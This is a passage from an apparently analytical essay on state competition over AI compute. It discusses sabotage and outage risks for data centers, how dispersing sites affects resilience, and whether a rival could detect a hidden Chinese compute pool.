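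Destroying chips doesn't necessarily destroy a model. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes, so its owner can easily keep copies elsewhere and run them on a few surviving chips. Sabotage is more effective against a project that is still training its model, or that needs to run millions of agents, than against one that has a finished model and needs only a few agents.

Another problem, raised by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, is that states may be unable to see how close their rivals are to a dangerous breakthrough. A new training method might leave no sign outside the laboratory. A state could then miss a real threat or attack a harmless project.

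### Outages and hidden pools

Accidents can also stop a large site. If faults and power cuts close each site 1 percent of the time, a country loses 1 percent of its compute on average, whether it has one site or five. With one site, it loses all its compute for nearly four days a year. Five sites that fail independently would almost never all be down at once, so most users could keep working. A short outage is less serious for a training run than for a hospital using AI, because the training team can usually restart from a saved copy.

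Spreading one training run across several sites can make interruptions more common. If a run needs five sites, and each works 99 percent of the time independently of the others, all five are working only 95 percent of the time (0.99⁵), and the run stops for about 18 days a year. Dispersal protects training only if the run can continue when a site fails.

Shared software can fail even when the data centers are undamaged. In October 2025, a software fault in Amazon's cloud region in Virginia disrupted websites and apps around the world for many hours. A national scheduling platform could have a similar failure even if its chips were spread across 31 provinces.

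A rival can answer a new pool only if it knows the pool exists. Large sites are hard to hide because they need heavy power lines and cooling equipment. Harithas imagines disguising a site as, for example, a smelter or a dam. That would explain the electricity supply, but the cooling equipment might still reveal the site. The United States would also have months to notice the construction.

Satellite images can't show who is using the chips inside a building. Beijing could assign existing clusters in ten provinces to one developer without changing how the buildings look. A pool that spread out would be harder to use for one large training run, but it could run experiments and agents. American officials might learn of it from spies, from companies that had lost access to their chips, or from an unexpectedly good Chinese model. If they learned as late as Harithas expects, the Chinese project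 could finish a model before an American merger had begun.
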